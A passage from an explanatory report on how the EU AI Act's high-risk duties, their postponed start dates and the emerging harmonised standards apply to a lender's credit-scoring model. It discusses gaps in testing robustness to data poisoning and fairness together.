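One system has to meet all of these duties at the same time. They are much less specific than the lender's own requirement, because the Act sets no numerical values for k, r, ε or the largest acceptable gap. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the provider (the organisation responsible for the system) has to justify what that means. The Act also gives no formula for trading one property against another, so a provider that improves fairness in a way that makes poisoning more damaging has to find an acceptable balance itself. NIST's advice to evaluate the properties together would help, but it is voluntary.

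The Act deals with some of the gaps between testing and use. A company that changes another provider's system in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers also need written agreements with suppliers of models and components that set out what information and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. A lender that uses an open-source component may therefore have no supplier obliged to help it.

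None of the high-risk duties in the table apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, they are due to start on 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

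Systems already in use when the duties begin generally do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same design on new records would count as a significant change. This matters for the lender because retraining can bring in newly poisoned records even when the software stays the same.

### The missing technical standards

Technical standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements that engineers can check. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared since, and Ingenieros.es'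 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to 19 October 2026.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards by subject. Combined with the later news, it gives this picture:

| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
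| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |

The finished standard covers how an organisation manages its work. A lender could follow it fully and still have no agreed test for how much poisoned training data its model can withstand or how much its approval rates may differ between groups.

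CEN/CLC/JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, includes measures and tests for poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, and requirements on what testers should assume an attacker knows. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. It aims for protection suited to the system's purpose and risks, so a provider that complies would have evidence of good practice rather than a certificate.

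A second route to compliance covers cybersecurity alone. The 2026 amendments treat a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Standards for that law are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026. Duties concerning bias and the quality of training data remain separate.

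The choice of tests and thresholds will affect how much unfairness or leakage people have to accept, so it matters who makes that choice. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the European Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Dividing the subjects between standards could also leave the interactions between defences untested. The cybersecurity draft provides for composite tests, but its scope is cybersecurity. It leaves data governance and fundamental rights to other requirements, and bias has its own draft. Suppose the lender passes its poisoning tests, then adds a fairness constraint to satisfy the bias standard, and the constraint gives poisoned records more influence. The lender will not find this out unless it repeats the tests on the new model and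 measures the approval gap under attack.
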